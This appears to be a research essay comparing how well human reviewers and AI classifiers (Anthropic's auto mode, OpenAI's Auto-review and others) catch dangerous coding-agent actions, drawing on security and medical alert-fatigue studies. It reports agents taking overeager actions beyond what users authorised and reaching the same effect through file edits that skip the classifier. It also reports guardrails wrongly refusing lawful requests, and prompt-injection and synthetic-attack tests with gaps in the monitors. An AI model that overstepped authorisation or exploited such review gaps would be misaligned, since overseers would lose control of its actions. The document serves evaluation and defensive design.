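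None of the experiments on agent approvals tested the strongest form of careful review, in which an operator allows ten minutes for each action and has a second person check it. If two people each caught 75% and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch about 94%, close to the 95% assumed earlier for a careful reviewer. But two people who see the same uninformative prompt will tend to miss the same things. Visual search experiments have had mixed results on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect.

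In March, Anthropic measured that its classifier caught 83% of real overeager actions. Switching to that classifier makes a careful reviewer less safe only if the reviewer would have caught more than 83% of the same actions, and 83% is within the range of human catch rates. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a regression for careful users, which is therefore plausible for people who know exactly what they asked for and can see what the command will do. For someone who approves `npm run build` after reading only the command, the classifier might well be safer, provided it can see what the script contains.

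## Why do a classifier's catch rates differ so much between tests?

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode caught 83% of a set of dangerous actions. That is far more than the 14% that Anthropic's paid testers caught of a different set. A month later, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that auto mode caught 19% of the dangerous actions in its test, barely more than the testers did. Neither result is a mistake, because the two tests of auto mode used different actions and counted different things.

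| System and tester | Actions tested | Who or what decided that an action was dangerous | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic, March | 52 real overeager actions from employees' sessions | An employee refused it, or someone flagged it later | 17% missed |
| Auto mode, Anthropic, March | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Anthropic generated each one as a leak | 5.7% missed |
| Auto mode, Anthropic, March | 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Not stated | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
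| Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues, April | Synthetic overeager actions, number not given | OpenAI designed each one to be dangerous | 90.3% caught |
| Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues, April | Synthetic prompt injections, number not given | OpenAI designed each one to be dangerous | 99.3% caught |
| Auto mode, Ji and colleagues, April | 253 actions by an agent working on 128 ambiguous prompts | A fixed rule about what the user had authorised, applied by a model | 81.0% missed |
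| Auto mode, Apollo Research for Anthropic, August | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions, number not given | Apollo designed each one as an attack | 12% missed, then 7% after changes |
| Auto mode, Trajectory Labs for Anthropic, August | 720 prompt injection attempts | The attack reached its goal | None succeeded |

A 17% miss rate on 52 actions is about 9 misses. With such a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 9% to 30% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples), so the catch rate could be anywhere from 70% to 91%. That range includes the 89% from Anthropic's August experiment and Auto-review's 90.3%, so the figures don't establish that auto mode improved over the summer or that Auto-review is the better classifier. But the range is far above the 19% that auto mode caught in Ji and colleagues' test, so chance can't explain that gap.

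Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. For the actions that employees refused, the human catch rate is 100% by construction. The set can therefore be used to test a classifier, but not to compare one with a person.

### Actions that never reach the classifier

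Ji and colleagues' benchmark, AmPermBench, covers four routine tasks: deleting stale git branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting unhealthy services and deleting old files from cloud storage. The prompts vary in how precisely the user names the target, how many items the wording could cover, and whether the work touches a production system. A fixed rule determines which items the user authorised in each prompt, based on the ticket number, owner and environment.

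Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the prompts in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools and attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another Claude model checked each action against the answer key. A human annotator who rechecked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

| Actions | Dangerous | Dangerous and blocked | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 27 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
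| The 160 that reached the classifier | 91 | 27 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Auto mode lets edits to files inside the project run without review, and 36.8% of the actions were edits of this kind. A system's catch rate is therefore lower than its classifier's:

system catch rate = share of dangerous actions that reach the classifier × classifier's catch rate

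Here the classifier received 91 of the 142 dangerous actions and caught 27, or 19% of the total. Even a perfect classifier would have caught only 64%, because it would never have received the rest. The agent wasn't trying to avoid review. For example, when it couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it opened `jobs.json` and edited the list of jobs directly.

The test environment probably exaggerates this problem. The storage task accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, and 49 of those 78 were edits to a file that stood in for the contents of cloud storage. Editing a local list doesn't delete anything from real cloud storage. Ji and colleagues point out that some real projects keep live settings in ordinary files, such as those that define a company's servers. Even in those projects, an edit often takes effect only when a later command applies it, and the classifier would receive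 that command. Without the storage task, auto mode missed 37 of 58 dangerous actions, or 64%, which is still far above 17%.

Auto-review has a wider gap of this kind, because it reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several approval systems in October but left out Auto-review, because most of the harms tested would never have reached it. The 90.3% applies only to the actions Auto-review reviews, and the sandbox has to contain everything else.

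### Requests with more than one reading

Auto mode also missed 70% of the dangerous actions that did reach its classifier. The most likely reason is that the classifier lacked the information it needed. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the cluster has two jobs with that number, one of them a colleague's. The list that shows who owns each job is a tool result, and the classifier doesn't receive tool results.

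Without that list, the classifier seems to have relied on how sweeping a command looked. A command that deletes one branch looks routine, even if the branch belongs to somebody else. The classifier missed 94% of dangerous actions when the prompt named a single target, compared with 78% when the prompt covered a range of tickets, although differences between the tasks explain part of that gap.

The classifier blocked a larger share of actions on production systems, but it was not much more accurate. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, while its false-block rate rose from 9% to 35%. Part of that rise comes from counting the same restart more than once, because the agent often retried a blocked restart one service at a time and each refusal counted as another false block.

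Auto mode made little difference on these prompts compared with no check at all. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely in auto mode and 38 in bypass mode.

AmPermBench is a stress test that places authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, and Ji and colleagues warn against applying its rates to ordinary work. But it tests a weakness that Anthropic acknowledges in auto mode's documentation, which Willison quotes as warning that the classifier may allow risky actions "if user intent is ambiguous". Such ambiguity does arise in practice. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a follow-up that tests agents rather than classifiers, builds 69 tasks from public incident reports, security advisories, news stories and tool documentation. However, nobody has published an estimate of how often an ordinary request is this ambiguous, so it is impossible to say whether a typical user's miss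 rate is closer to 17% or 70%.

Anthropic has also given the classifier more context since April. For example, the classifier now checks whether a push would go to a public or private repository. This may help with some of the branch tasks, but it wouldn't help with file edits inside the project, which still skipped the classifier in the version that Wu, Chen and colleagues ran in October.

### How serious does an action have to be?

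The same classifier's catch rate can change when testers change which actions they count as dangerous. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. If the researchers were right, some of those cases weren't dangerous, and the fair figure is between 90.2% and 99.3%. Their agreement would be more convincing if they had judged the cases without knowing Auto-review's decisions, but the paper doesn't specify whether they did.

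The classifier's threshold affects its catch rate just as much. Auto mode's more cautious first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. With the second stage added, the system missed 17% and blocked 0.4%. Using only the first stage would have raised the catch rate to 93%, but users would have had about twenty times as many false blocks.

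Some tests count whole sessions instead of actions. Auto-review scored 96.1% on a benchmark called MonitoringBench, where it got credit for a session if it would have rejected any action in it. If a classifier catches a share c of dangerous actions, a session contains n of them and its errors are independent, then:

session catch rate = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

If a test counts a session as caught when the classifier blocks any action in it, a classifier that catches only 66% of dangerous actions would score about 96% on sessions with three of them. Even blocking a harmless action by mistake would count. A session score is reasonable for a monitor meant to raise an alarm about an agent, but much less useful for a permission check, because the first dangerous action may already have deleted the database by the time the classifier blocks the third.

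### Synthetic attacks

Auto mode missed 5.7% of Anthropic's synthetic data leaks, which is below the lower end of the interval for its miss rate on real overeager actions. Synthetic cases are quick to produce in large numbers, but they tend to be easier to classify. Sending passwords to an unknown website, for example, has nothing to do with what the user asked for, but an overeager action is usually related to the request, so the classifier also has to judge what the user consented to.

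Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, made its synthetic attacks harder by searching for ones that worked. It inserted the attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, and Apollo retested it with attacks that Anthropic had never received. According to Anthropic, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

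The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers both the shared and withheld attacks, so it partly reflects attacks Anthropic had already studied. If auto mode had initially missed 12% of the withheld attacks, the two changes would bring its miss rate on them to about 7.8%. That suggests most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

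The prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs provides less evidence about the classifier than its perfect score suggests. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But even in bypass mode, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time because the models rarely followed the injected instructions, so a classifier that blocked nothing would have scored almost as well. And if repeated runs of a scenario usually end the same way, the test is closer to 72 trials than 720, and the true success rate of attacks on similar scenarios could be as high as about 4%.

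The results for Codex, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, are more informative because more attacks got through. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review and the sandbox together prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. That is far below the 99.3% that OpenAI measured on its own injections. The comparison is limited because Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools, not either company's, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

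An outside researcher later reported a successful attack on the same mode, which illustrates that testing against a fixed set of attacks can show only that those attacks fail.

### Identical commands with different effects

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues tested approval systems on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless version. In one pair, the user asks the agent to deploy a project by running `./tool`. The tool deploys the project in both versions, but in the dangerous one it also overwrites a source file. The request and the command are identical, so an approver that reads only those cannot tell which version is dangerous.

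Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 4 of the 102 dangerous tasks and the corresponding command in 4 of the 102 twins. The researchers' own system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command without network access and gives a short report of what changed to a model that approves or rejects the command. If the model rejects it, Caper restores the snapshot. Caper blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the twins. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the twins, so the improvement came from the information in the report and not from a stricter model.

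The researchers ran auto mode through the official Claude Code program, but with an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent. The results therefore reflect auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic ships. The researchers also developed a competing system and built the tasks to expose this weakness.

Wu, Chen and colleagues mainly measure the share of tasks that end in harm, which differs from a miss rate because many tasks end without harm even when no actions are blocked. On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran with no approval step. Auto mode therefore reduced harm by about a quarter, though this figure is approximate because the two runs used different agent software.

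### Who decides the correct answer?

Every catch rate depends on an answer key, and answer keys contain errors. SABER's original key labeled some harmless steps as dangerous, such as writing a script without running it. When Wu, Chen and colleagues corrected it, auto mode's rate of harmful outcomes fell from 16.0% to 14.8% and Caper's from 9.0% to 6.7%. Anyone can fix factual errors like these. A harder problem is that the answer for the same action can differ depending on whether it is based on expert judgment, the needs of the task or the user's view.

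Experts usually agree on whether an action is allowed when the evidence of permission is explicit. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 scenarios in which the operation stays the same and only the permission changes. For example, a refund is allowed while an employee has delegated authority and forbidden once the company has revoked it. Each scenario has two allowed and two forbidden versions, so a guardrail that always blocks or always allows gets half of them wrong. Three security experts, working separately, agreed on 186 of the 200 versions.

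Of the eight guardrail setups tested, two judged all 160 test cases correctly. Qwen3Guard, a filter for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden requests, presumably because a refund request doesn't look harmful. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, one of the two with perfect scores, did much worse on 1,215 requests taken from public access-control examples. It got most of the dangerous requests right but wrongly refused 174 of the 767 lawful ones. Both test sets had clear answers, so a guardrail's error rates can change a lot between tests even when nobody disputes the labels.

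Jing and colleagues also found that a high catch rate can come from a malfunction. With one review format, a small model let through none of the 80 forbidden requests, but it refused only 22 of them. The system blocked the other 58 by default because the model's output was unreadable. Only 10 of the 80 lawful requests got through. Fixing the output format raised that to 71 while still stopping every forbidden request. Blocking by default is sensible when a review fails, but counting those blocks as catches overstates how well the classifier distinguishes forbidden requests from lawful ones.

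#### What the task needs

Another possible standard is whether the task requires the action. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, took 97 simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks and generated calls that each task didn't need, from checking an account balance to paying a stranger. They counted every such call that a system allowed as leakage, and weighted it by harm:

leakage = total weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ total weight of all unneeded calls

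A reversible read has a weight of 1, and an irreversible action that affects other people or money has a weight of 27. Auto mode's leakage was 0.30 with these weights and 0.54 with all calls weighted equally. The equal-weight figure was higher because much of what auto mode allowed was harmless.

Anthropic designed auto mode to stop destructive or irreversible actions. Checking a balance unnecessarily is neither, so that 54% isn't a miss rate in the usual sense. Auto mode also refused at most 2.5% of the calls permitted for a task, a lower rate than any of the other systems. It is lax if every call must be strictly necessary, but many users would prefer it to a system that flags every extra read.

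Auto mode's verdict depends heavily on who asked for the action. Sharma and colleagues used the system prompt to make the agent propose each call. When they put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. All of those would count as misses if the answer key didn't account for the user's request.

#### What the user would choose

A classifier could also try to predict the user's own decision. Researchers developed this approach for phones. Android asked about a permission the first time an app needed it, then reused the answer even when circumstances had changed. Wijesekera and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, followed 131 Android users and built a classifier that predicted their privacy decisions with 96.8% accuracy.

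In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues adapted the idea to agents. They had about 200 people train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share. Their model, which combines each person's earlier answers with those of similar people, predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. A program that always shared would have scored 69.3%, because people chose to share that often. Without a person's earlier answers, the model scored 66.9%, worse than always sharing.

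The 85.1% also leaves out the hardest cases, because the researchers kept only the "always" and "never" answers and excluded those where participants said yes or no just this once. The model allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had answered with "never".

Predicting preferences makes sense for personal data, because people differ and nobody else can say they are wrong. Participants split roughly 55 to 45 on whether to share account credentials, so even the majority answer would be wrong for nearly half of them. Predicting preferences makes less sense for shell commands, because whether a script deletes a database is a question of fact, and the user may not know the answer.

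Even with personal data, people's choices partly reflected misunderstandings. When participants wrongly believed that a task required a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. A model trained on those answers would learn to share the data too and score well for doing so.

#### Recorded approvals

Logs of past approvals are the easiest answer key to get, since a company with many users already has millions of them, but they are also the worst one for permission prompts. Suppose users answer 10,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous (an invented base rate of 1%). They refuse 300 requests, close to the 3% that Claude Code users refuse. Those 300 include only 14 of the dangerous ones, matching the 14% that Anthropic's testers caught. The table compares three possible classifiers with that record.

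| Classifier | Agreement with the users' decisions | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the users exactly | 100% | 14 of 100 |
| Approves everything | 97.0% | 0 of 100 |
| Blocks only the dangerous actions | 96.3% | 100 of 100 |

The perfect classifier comes last because it loses 86 points for blocking dangerous actions that users approved and another 286 for allowing harmless actions that they refused for reasons other than danger. A company that trained or selected its classifier by agreement with the record of users' decisions would automate users' habit of approving actions.

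The same problem affects Trębacz and colleagues' finding that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. In the invented example, the perfect classifier also approves 99.1% of the requests that users approved (9,614 of 9,700). The match is a coincidence, but it shows that a reviewer could get this score either by being slightly too strict or by correcting its users' mistakes. OpenAI avoids most of the problem by testing safety separately.

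Past decisions can still help if they are good ones. Sharma and colleagues also tested Wu, Yang and colleagues' permission assistant, and its leakage fell from 0.08 with no history of earlier decisions to 0.02 with a history of only correct answers. However, the assistant also refused about 12% of the calls that the tasks needed, up from 4%. Few users could supply a history like that, and Sharma and colleagues didn't test one in which someone had approved 97% of requests, most of them unread.

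## What do ignored alerts and warnings in computer security show?

Security teams were sorting long streams of mostly harmless alerts well before coding agents existed. A security operations centre, or SOC, is a team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks. Its software raises an alert when something matches a suspicious pattern, such as a login from an unfamiliar country. In a step called triage, an analyst then closes the alert as harmless or escalates it for investigation. Closing an alert is like approving a permission prompt, because if the analyst is wrong, there may be no second check.

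Security teams can receive far more alerts than people could read one by one. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts that the security operations centre (SOC) of an American supercomputing centre collected over four years, an average of about 79,000 a day.

### Self-reports and vendor surveys

Most research on alert fatigue in security operations centres (SOCs) relies on what analysts report and doesn't measure what they do. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) found 55 papers with user studies in this area, of which 34 relied on interviews, nine on questionnaires, and only seven had people carry out a practical exercise. Tariq and colleagues (2025) reviewed the causes of alert fatigue and the proposed remedies in *Alert Fatigue in Security Operations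 Centres*, published in ACM Computing Surveys, but a review can't offer better measurements than the studies it draws on.

The best-known interview study, *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centers (SOCs). The 99% is one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false. Most of the false alarms were what some analysts call benign triggers, where the software correctly matched a pattern but the activity was legitimate. One customer sold a "drop table", apparently a folding side table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use.

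Of the 20 people surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and two disagreed. Yet Kokulu and colleagues had found in 2019 that analysts didn't consider false alarms a serious problem. Both studies may describe their participants' opinions accurately, but neither measured how often a tired analyst dismisses an alert about a real attack.

The often-quoted counts of alerts per day and shares of alerts ignored come from surveys by vendors, which usually sell products that promise to reduce alerts. Vectra AI's *Alert fatigue explained*, for example, cites a Microsoft and Omdia report in which 46% of alerts were false. Yadav (2025), in *How to Solve the Problem of Alert Fatigue*, a marketing post for the security company Cyjax, puts the share of alerts ignored at up to 62% but names no study. Even if the 62% were accurate, it wouldn't be a miss rate, because ignored alerts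 can include harmless ones.

### The alarm at Target

In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target. A 2014 staff report for the US Senate's commerce committee concluded that Target apparently failed to respond to several automated warnings about the malware. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, Target had installed a $1.6 million detection system from FireEye some months before the theft. The system raised an alarm, and Target's security operations center in Bangalore passed it on to the Minneapolis center, which took no action.

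Target later said that its team had evaluated the activity and decided that it didn't need immediate follow-up. If so, the team misjudged the warning rather than missing it, and alert fatigue may be only part of the explanation. Target's security staff had also turned off the function that let the detection system delete malware automatically, so its correct warning could only help if someone acted on it. Many SOCs turn this function off because they distrust tools that raise so many false alarms and don't want one to disrupt the business. A single breach can't show how often staff fail to act on correct warnings, since alarms that analysts handle well rarely make the news.

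### How many threats do analysts catch?

Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre (SOC) six cases from that SOC's own past alerts, with about five minutes for each. The analysts were right 83% of the time. Two of the cases were real threats. Nine analysts recognised one and ten recognised the other, so together they caught 79% (19 of 24). The other four cases were false alarms, and the analysts misjudged or skipped 7 of the 48 responses to them. They could correctly explain only 22 of their 60 correct verdicts, and some said they had closed an alert because the activity felt normal.

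A larger trial produced the same catch rate. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested Microsoft's triage agent with 167 professional analysts, who each sorted 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Experts had determined which emails were malicious. The 52 analysts who worked without AI caught 79% of the malicious emails, but they flagged about 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared. The scoring encouraged this, since catching a malicious email earned four points and clearing a harmless one earned only one.

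The two studies' matching 79% figures are a coincidence, since the tasks were quite different, and the first figure comes from only 24 judgements. Still, the professionals in both studies missed about one threat in five, even though they knew they were looking for threats and had minutes for each case. Threats were also common, making up a third of the cases in one study and a fifth of the emails in the other.

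It is less clear whether frequent false alarms make analysts miss more threats. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) compared a group judging alarms that were 50% false with a group judging alarms that were 86% false. The second group took 40% longer, and its precision (the share of flagged alarms that were real threats) was 47% lower, but the two groups didn't differ reliably in the share of threats they caught. The higher share of false alarms could by itself explain most of the fall in precision. Someone who catches 80% of threats and wrongly flags 20% of harmless alarms would have a precision of 80% in the first condition and 39% in the second.

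Earlier experiments suggest the opposite. Dutt and colleagues (2012) found that people trained on alarms that were real 52% of the time later caught more threats than people trained on alarms that were real 12% of the time. Another experiment found that people got worse at spotting malicious emails as the emails became rarer. The threat rates in these experiments were all far higher than one in 1,000, which may be closer to the rate for permission prompts.

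### Automated triage

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a triage system at the security company Sophos that learns from analysts' decisions. It predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert, mainly from how analysts treated similar alerts over the previous day, week and month. If the predicted chance is low enough, AACT closes the alert before anyone sees it. Sophos still sends analysts a sample of the alerts due for closure, to find out how many deserved investigation.

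Researchers have also tried language models that search the logs before deciding. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five standard ways of setting up such an agent, along with their own system, AIDA. They used recorded attacks from a public research dataset that Turcotte and colleagues had also used to test AACT.

| System | Alerts removed from the analysts' queue | Threats missed | How the truth was established |
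|---|---|---|---|
| AACT at Sophos, over six months | 61% | 1.36% | Analysts' verdicts on a sample of alerts due for closure |
| AACT on the research dataset | 95% | 9.0% | Researchers had staged the attacks |
| Five standard language-model agents | 86% to 92% | 40% to 70% | Researchers had staged the attacks |
| AIDA | 82% | 3.1% | Researchers had staged the attacks |

The 1.36% measures how far AACT departs from the analysts, so it mostly leaves out threats that the analysts would also have missed. If the analysts catch 79% of threats, and AACT misses all the others plus 1.36% of those the analysts catch, AACT catches only about 78%. But the 1.36% is close to the right number for Sophos's decision to let AACT close alerts, because the analysts would have missed the other threats too.

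AACT also reproduced analysts' mistakes. For nearly all the threats it wrongly closed, another alert from the same attack reached an analyst. In the two exceptions, AACT had learned from earlier alerts that analysts had mislabelled. Sophos can usually correct such labels later because its customers report the errors. A company that trained a permission classifier on users' past approvals would seldom get such corrections.

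It can be hard to tell whether analysts' recorded verdicts are independent judgements. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, examined 74,909 alerts with verdicts and found that the category the alerting software had assigned predicted the verdict almost perfectly. When they compared a random alert that analysts had judged a threat with a random one judged harmless, the category ranked the threat higher about 99.5% of the time. The categories may be very good, past verdicts may have shaped them (which the researchers want security operations centres to check), or analysts may mostly accept the label they are given.

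#### Why the language models missed so much

The five standard agents in Tsegai and colleagues' test often treated an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. When an agent's searches returned no records, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the real attacks. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. One such method corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones. AIDA instead has a separate agent challenge a verdict, and a third agent requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it.

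AIDA's 3.1% miss rate is less impressive than it looks, because the attacks were very easy to separate from the harmless alerts. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing everything else would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts, with no false alarms. Nobody would have known to do that in advance, but the ease of separating the alerts makes the standard agents' results look even worse.

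Results from other tests of language models vary just as widely. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 was given 100 alerts, half of them attacks, and judged 98 correctly. It then caught four of the five attacks in a second set. The model in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) closed about 90% of false alarms, but also between a third and a half of the alerts that showed an attack. The researchers then simulated the response to 73 attacks. When a person reviewed every alert, the SOC contained 32 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. With automatic containment, it contained only 17, but in a median of 8.9 minutes and with 6 human reviews a day instead of 76. The reviewer was also simulated, so this is weak evidence about real analysts.

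#### People and an agent on the same emails

Bono's trial is the best direct comparison, because professional analysts and the agent judged the same emails. The agent caught all 11 malicious emails and raised no false alarms. The sample was small, though, and in Microsoft's larger internal tests the agent's catch rate was about 80%, almost the same as the unaided analysts'.

Analysts who could see the agent's verdict and reasons confirmed 88% of its correct "malicious" verdicts, so they would have let the other 12% of those emails through if they had made the final decision. Similarly, people in Yan's experiment approved many of the overreaching actions that a model had escalated to them.

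Bono also changed some of the agent's verdicts to test what happens when it is wrong. Analysts who saw a malicious email labelled harmless missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. From this, Bono argues that analysts needn't review emails the agent has cleared, and Microsoft's product closes those emails automatically. But the analysts caught 54% of the agent's mistakes, a far higher share than the 6 in 116 that Anthropic's testers caught. Whether a second look is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss would do and how many harmless items someone would have to read to find it.

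### Habituation

Ordinary users also see security warnings, but they aren't paid to read them. The main explanation for why they stop looking is habituation, a decrease in response to a repeated stimulus. Habituation doesn't require a decision to be careless, and it occurs even in very simple animals.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, showed people repeated warnings inside a brain scanner. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, used brain imaging and eye tracking to follow people over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week.

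Less brain activity doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions, since people need less effort to recognise something familiar. The second study therefore included a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their own phones and saw a permission warning for each. They heeded the warnings much less by the end, but the decline was considerably smaller when the warnings kept changing their appearance. This is probably the closest of the older experiments to a coding agent's permission prompts, though a few app installations a day leave people much more time to recover from habituation than a prompt every few minutes. Anthropic's testers blocked less as their sessions went on, and habituation carried over from work might also help explain why they blocked so little even at the start.

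The timing of a security message also affects whether people heed it. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) showed people security messages at different moments. People disregarded 74% of messages that appeared as they were closing a web page, 79% of those that interrupted a video, and 87% of those that appeared while they were transferring a confirmation code. They disregarded fewer messages that came between tasks. A permission prompt often reaches a developer who has turned to something else while the agent works, so its timing may explain part of the low human catch rate.

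### Browser warnings and their redesign

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), the largest field study of warnings, shows that people don't ignore all of them. It used data on 25.4 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm that a connection to a site is secure, but only about a third of Firefox's. They clicked through about a quarter of Chrome's malware and phishing warnings and about a tenth of Firefox's.

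The 70.2% isn't a miss rate, because most certificate warnings have innocent causes, such as a wrong clock on the user's computer or a badly configured site. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer et al., 2017) estimated that Chrome users saw hundreds of millions of spurious certificate warnings a month, so many of the people who clicked through were right to. Part of the gap between the browsers arose because Firefox remembered an exception by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on the next visit and so recorded more clicks from people who had already decided to trust a site.

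Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt et al., 2015) describes a version with simpler text, a prominent button leading back to safety, and a less visible link for continuing. In a field experiment, the share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points, so a better design can raise the human baseline.

However, the redesign didn't achieve its other goal of helping users understand the warning. It steered more people towards the safe option without making them much better at telling a dangerous site from a harmless one. That is acceptable when users lose little by turning back, but it would work badly for permission prompts. Suppose a similar design made developers refuse an extra 30% of all requests, whatever they contained. If 100 out of 100,000 requests were dangerous, the design would stop about 30 more dangerous actions and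 block almost 30,000 more harmless ones. Prompts that explain an action's consequences, like those Hossain and colleagues tested, are more promising.

### Analysts and developers

An analyst has several advantages over a developer at a permission prompt. Triage is the analyst's job, and an analyst can search logs, look up who owns a machine or ask a senior colleague. A developer who spent five minutes on each of 200 daily prompts would need almost 17 hours. Their incentives also differ. Some analysts who monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they tend to report too much because they fear looking incompetent or being fined. When a developer refuses a request, the developer's own work stops.

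Security analysts and people approving an agent's actions also judge different things. An alert appears because software has already found something suspicious, whereas a permission prompt appears for a whole class of commands, most of them routine. In the Sophos data, about 13% of alerts led to an investigation. The analysts' 79% is therefore a better guide to how well people might handle the few requests that a classifier flags than to how well they would do under manual approval, where nearly every request is harmless.

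Developers have an advantage over analysts at an outside security provider because they usually know their own project, while the analysts may never have seen the customer's systems. In an experiment, Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015) found that knowing the particular network helped people judge alarms more than general security expertise did. Developers' advantage shrinks as the agent writes more of the code.

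SOCs have also improved the alerts themselves. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that detection rules cause much more work when they don't limit repeated alerts or don't separate successful attacks from failed ones. It also found that one SOC could design better rules to reduce its workload without losing coverage. Similarly, a coding agent could stop asking about commands that can't do harm.

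## What does alert fatigue in medicine show?

Medicine has the longest record of research on ignored warnings. In a series of studies, experts reviewed warnings that clinicians had dismissed and judged which dismissals were mistakes. There are few comparable studies of security alerts.

Most of these studies concern drug-safety alerts. When a doctor orders a drug through a hospital's computer system, software compares the order with the patient's allergies, other medicines, age and kidney function, and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can change the order or override the alert by going ahead anyway. Overriding an alert is like approving a command that a classifier has flagged, and if the alert was right, the override is a miss.

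*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, 46% to 96%. More recently, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts.

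### Many overrides are correct

In two studies, Nanji and colleagues examined how often clinicians were wrong to override drug alerts. The first, which HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts* summarises, covered 157,483 alerts on about two million outpatient drug orders. Clinicians overrode 53% of the alerts, and the researchers classified about half of those overrides as appropriate. The second covered three years of inpatient care at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode 73% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60% of overrides were appropriate, but the share was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts and only 2% for suggestions to change a drug because of the patient's kidneys.

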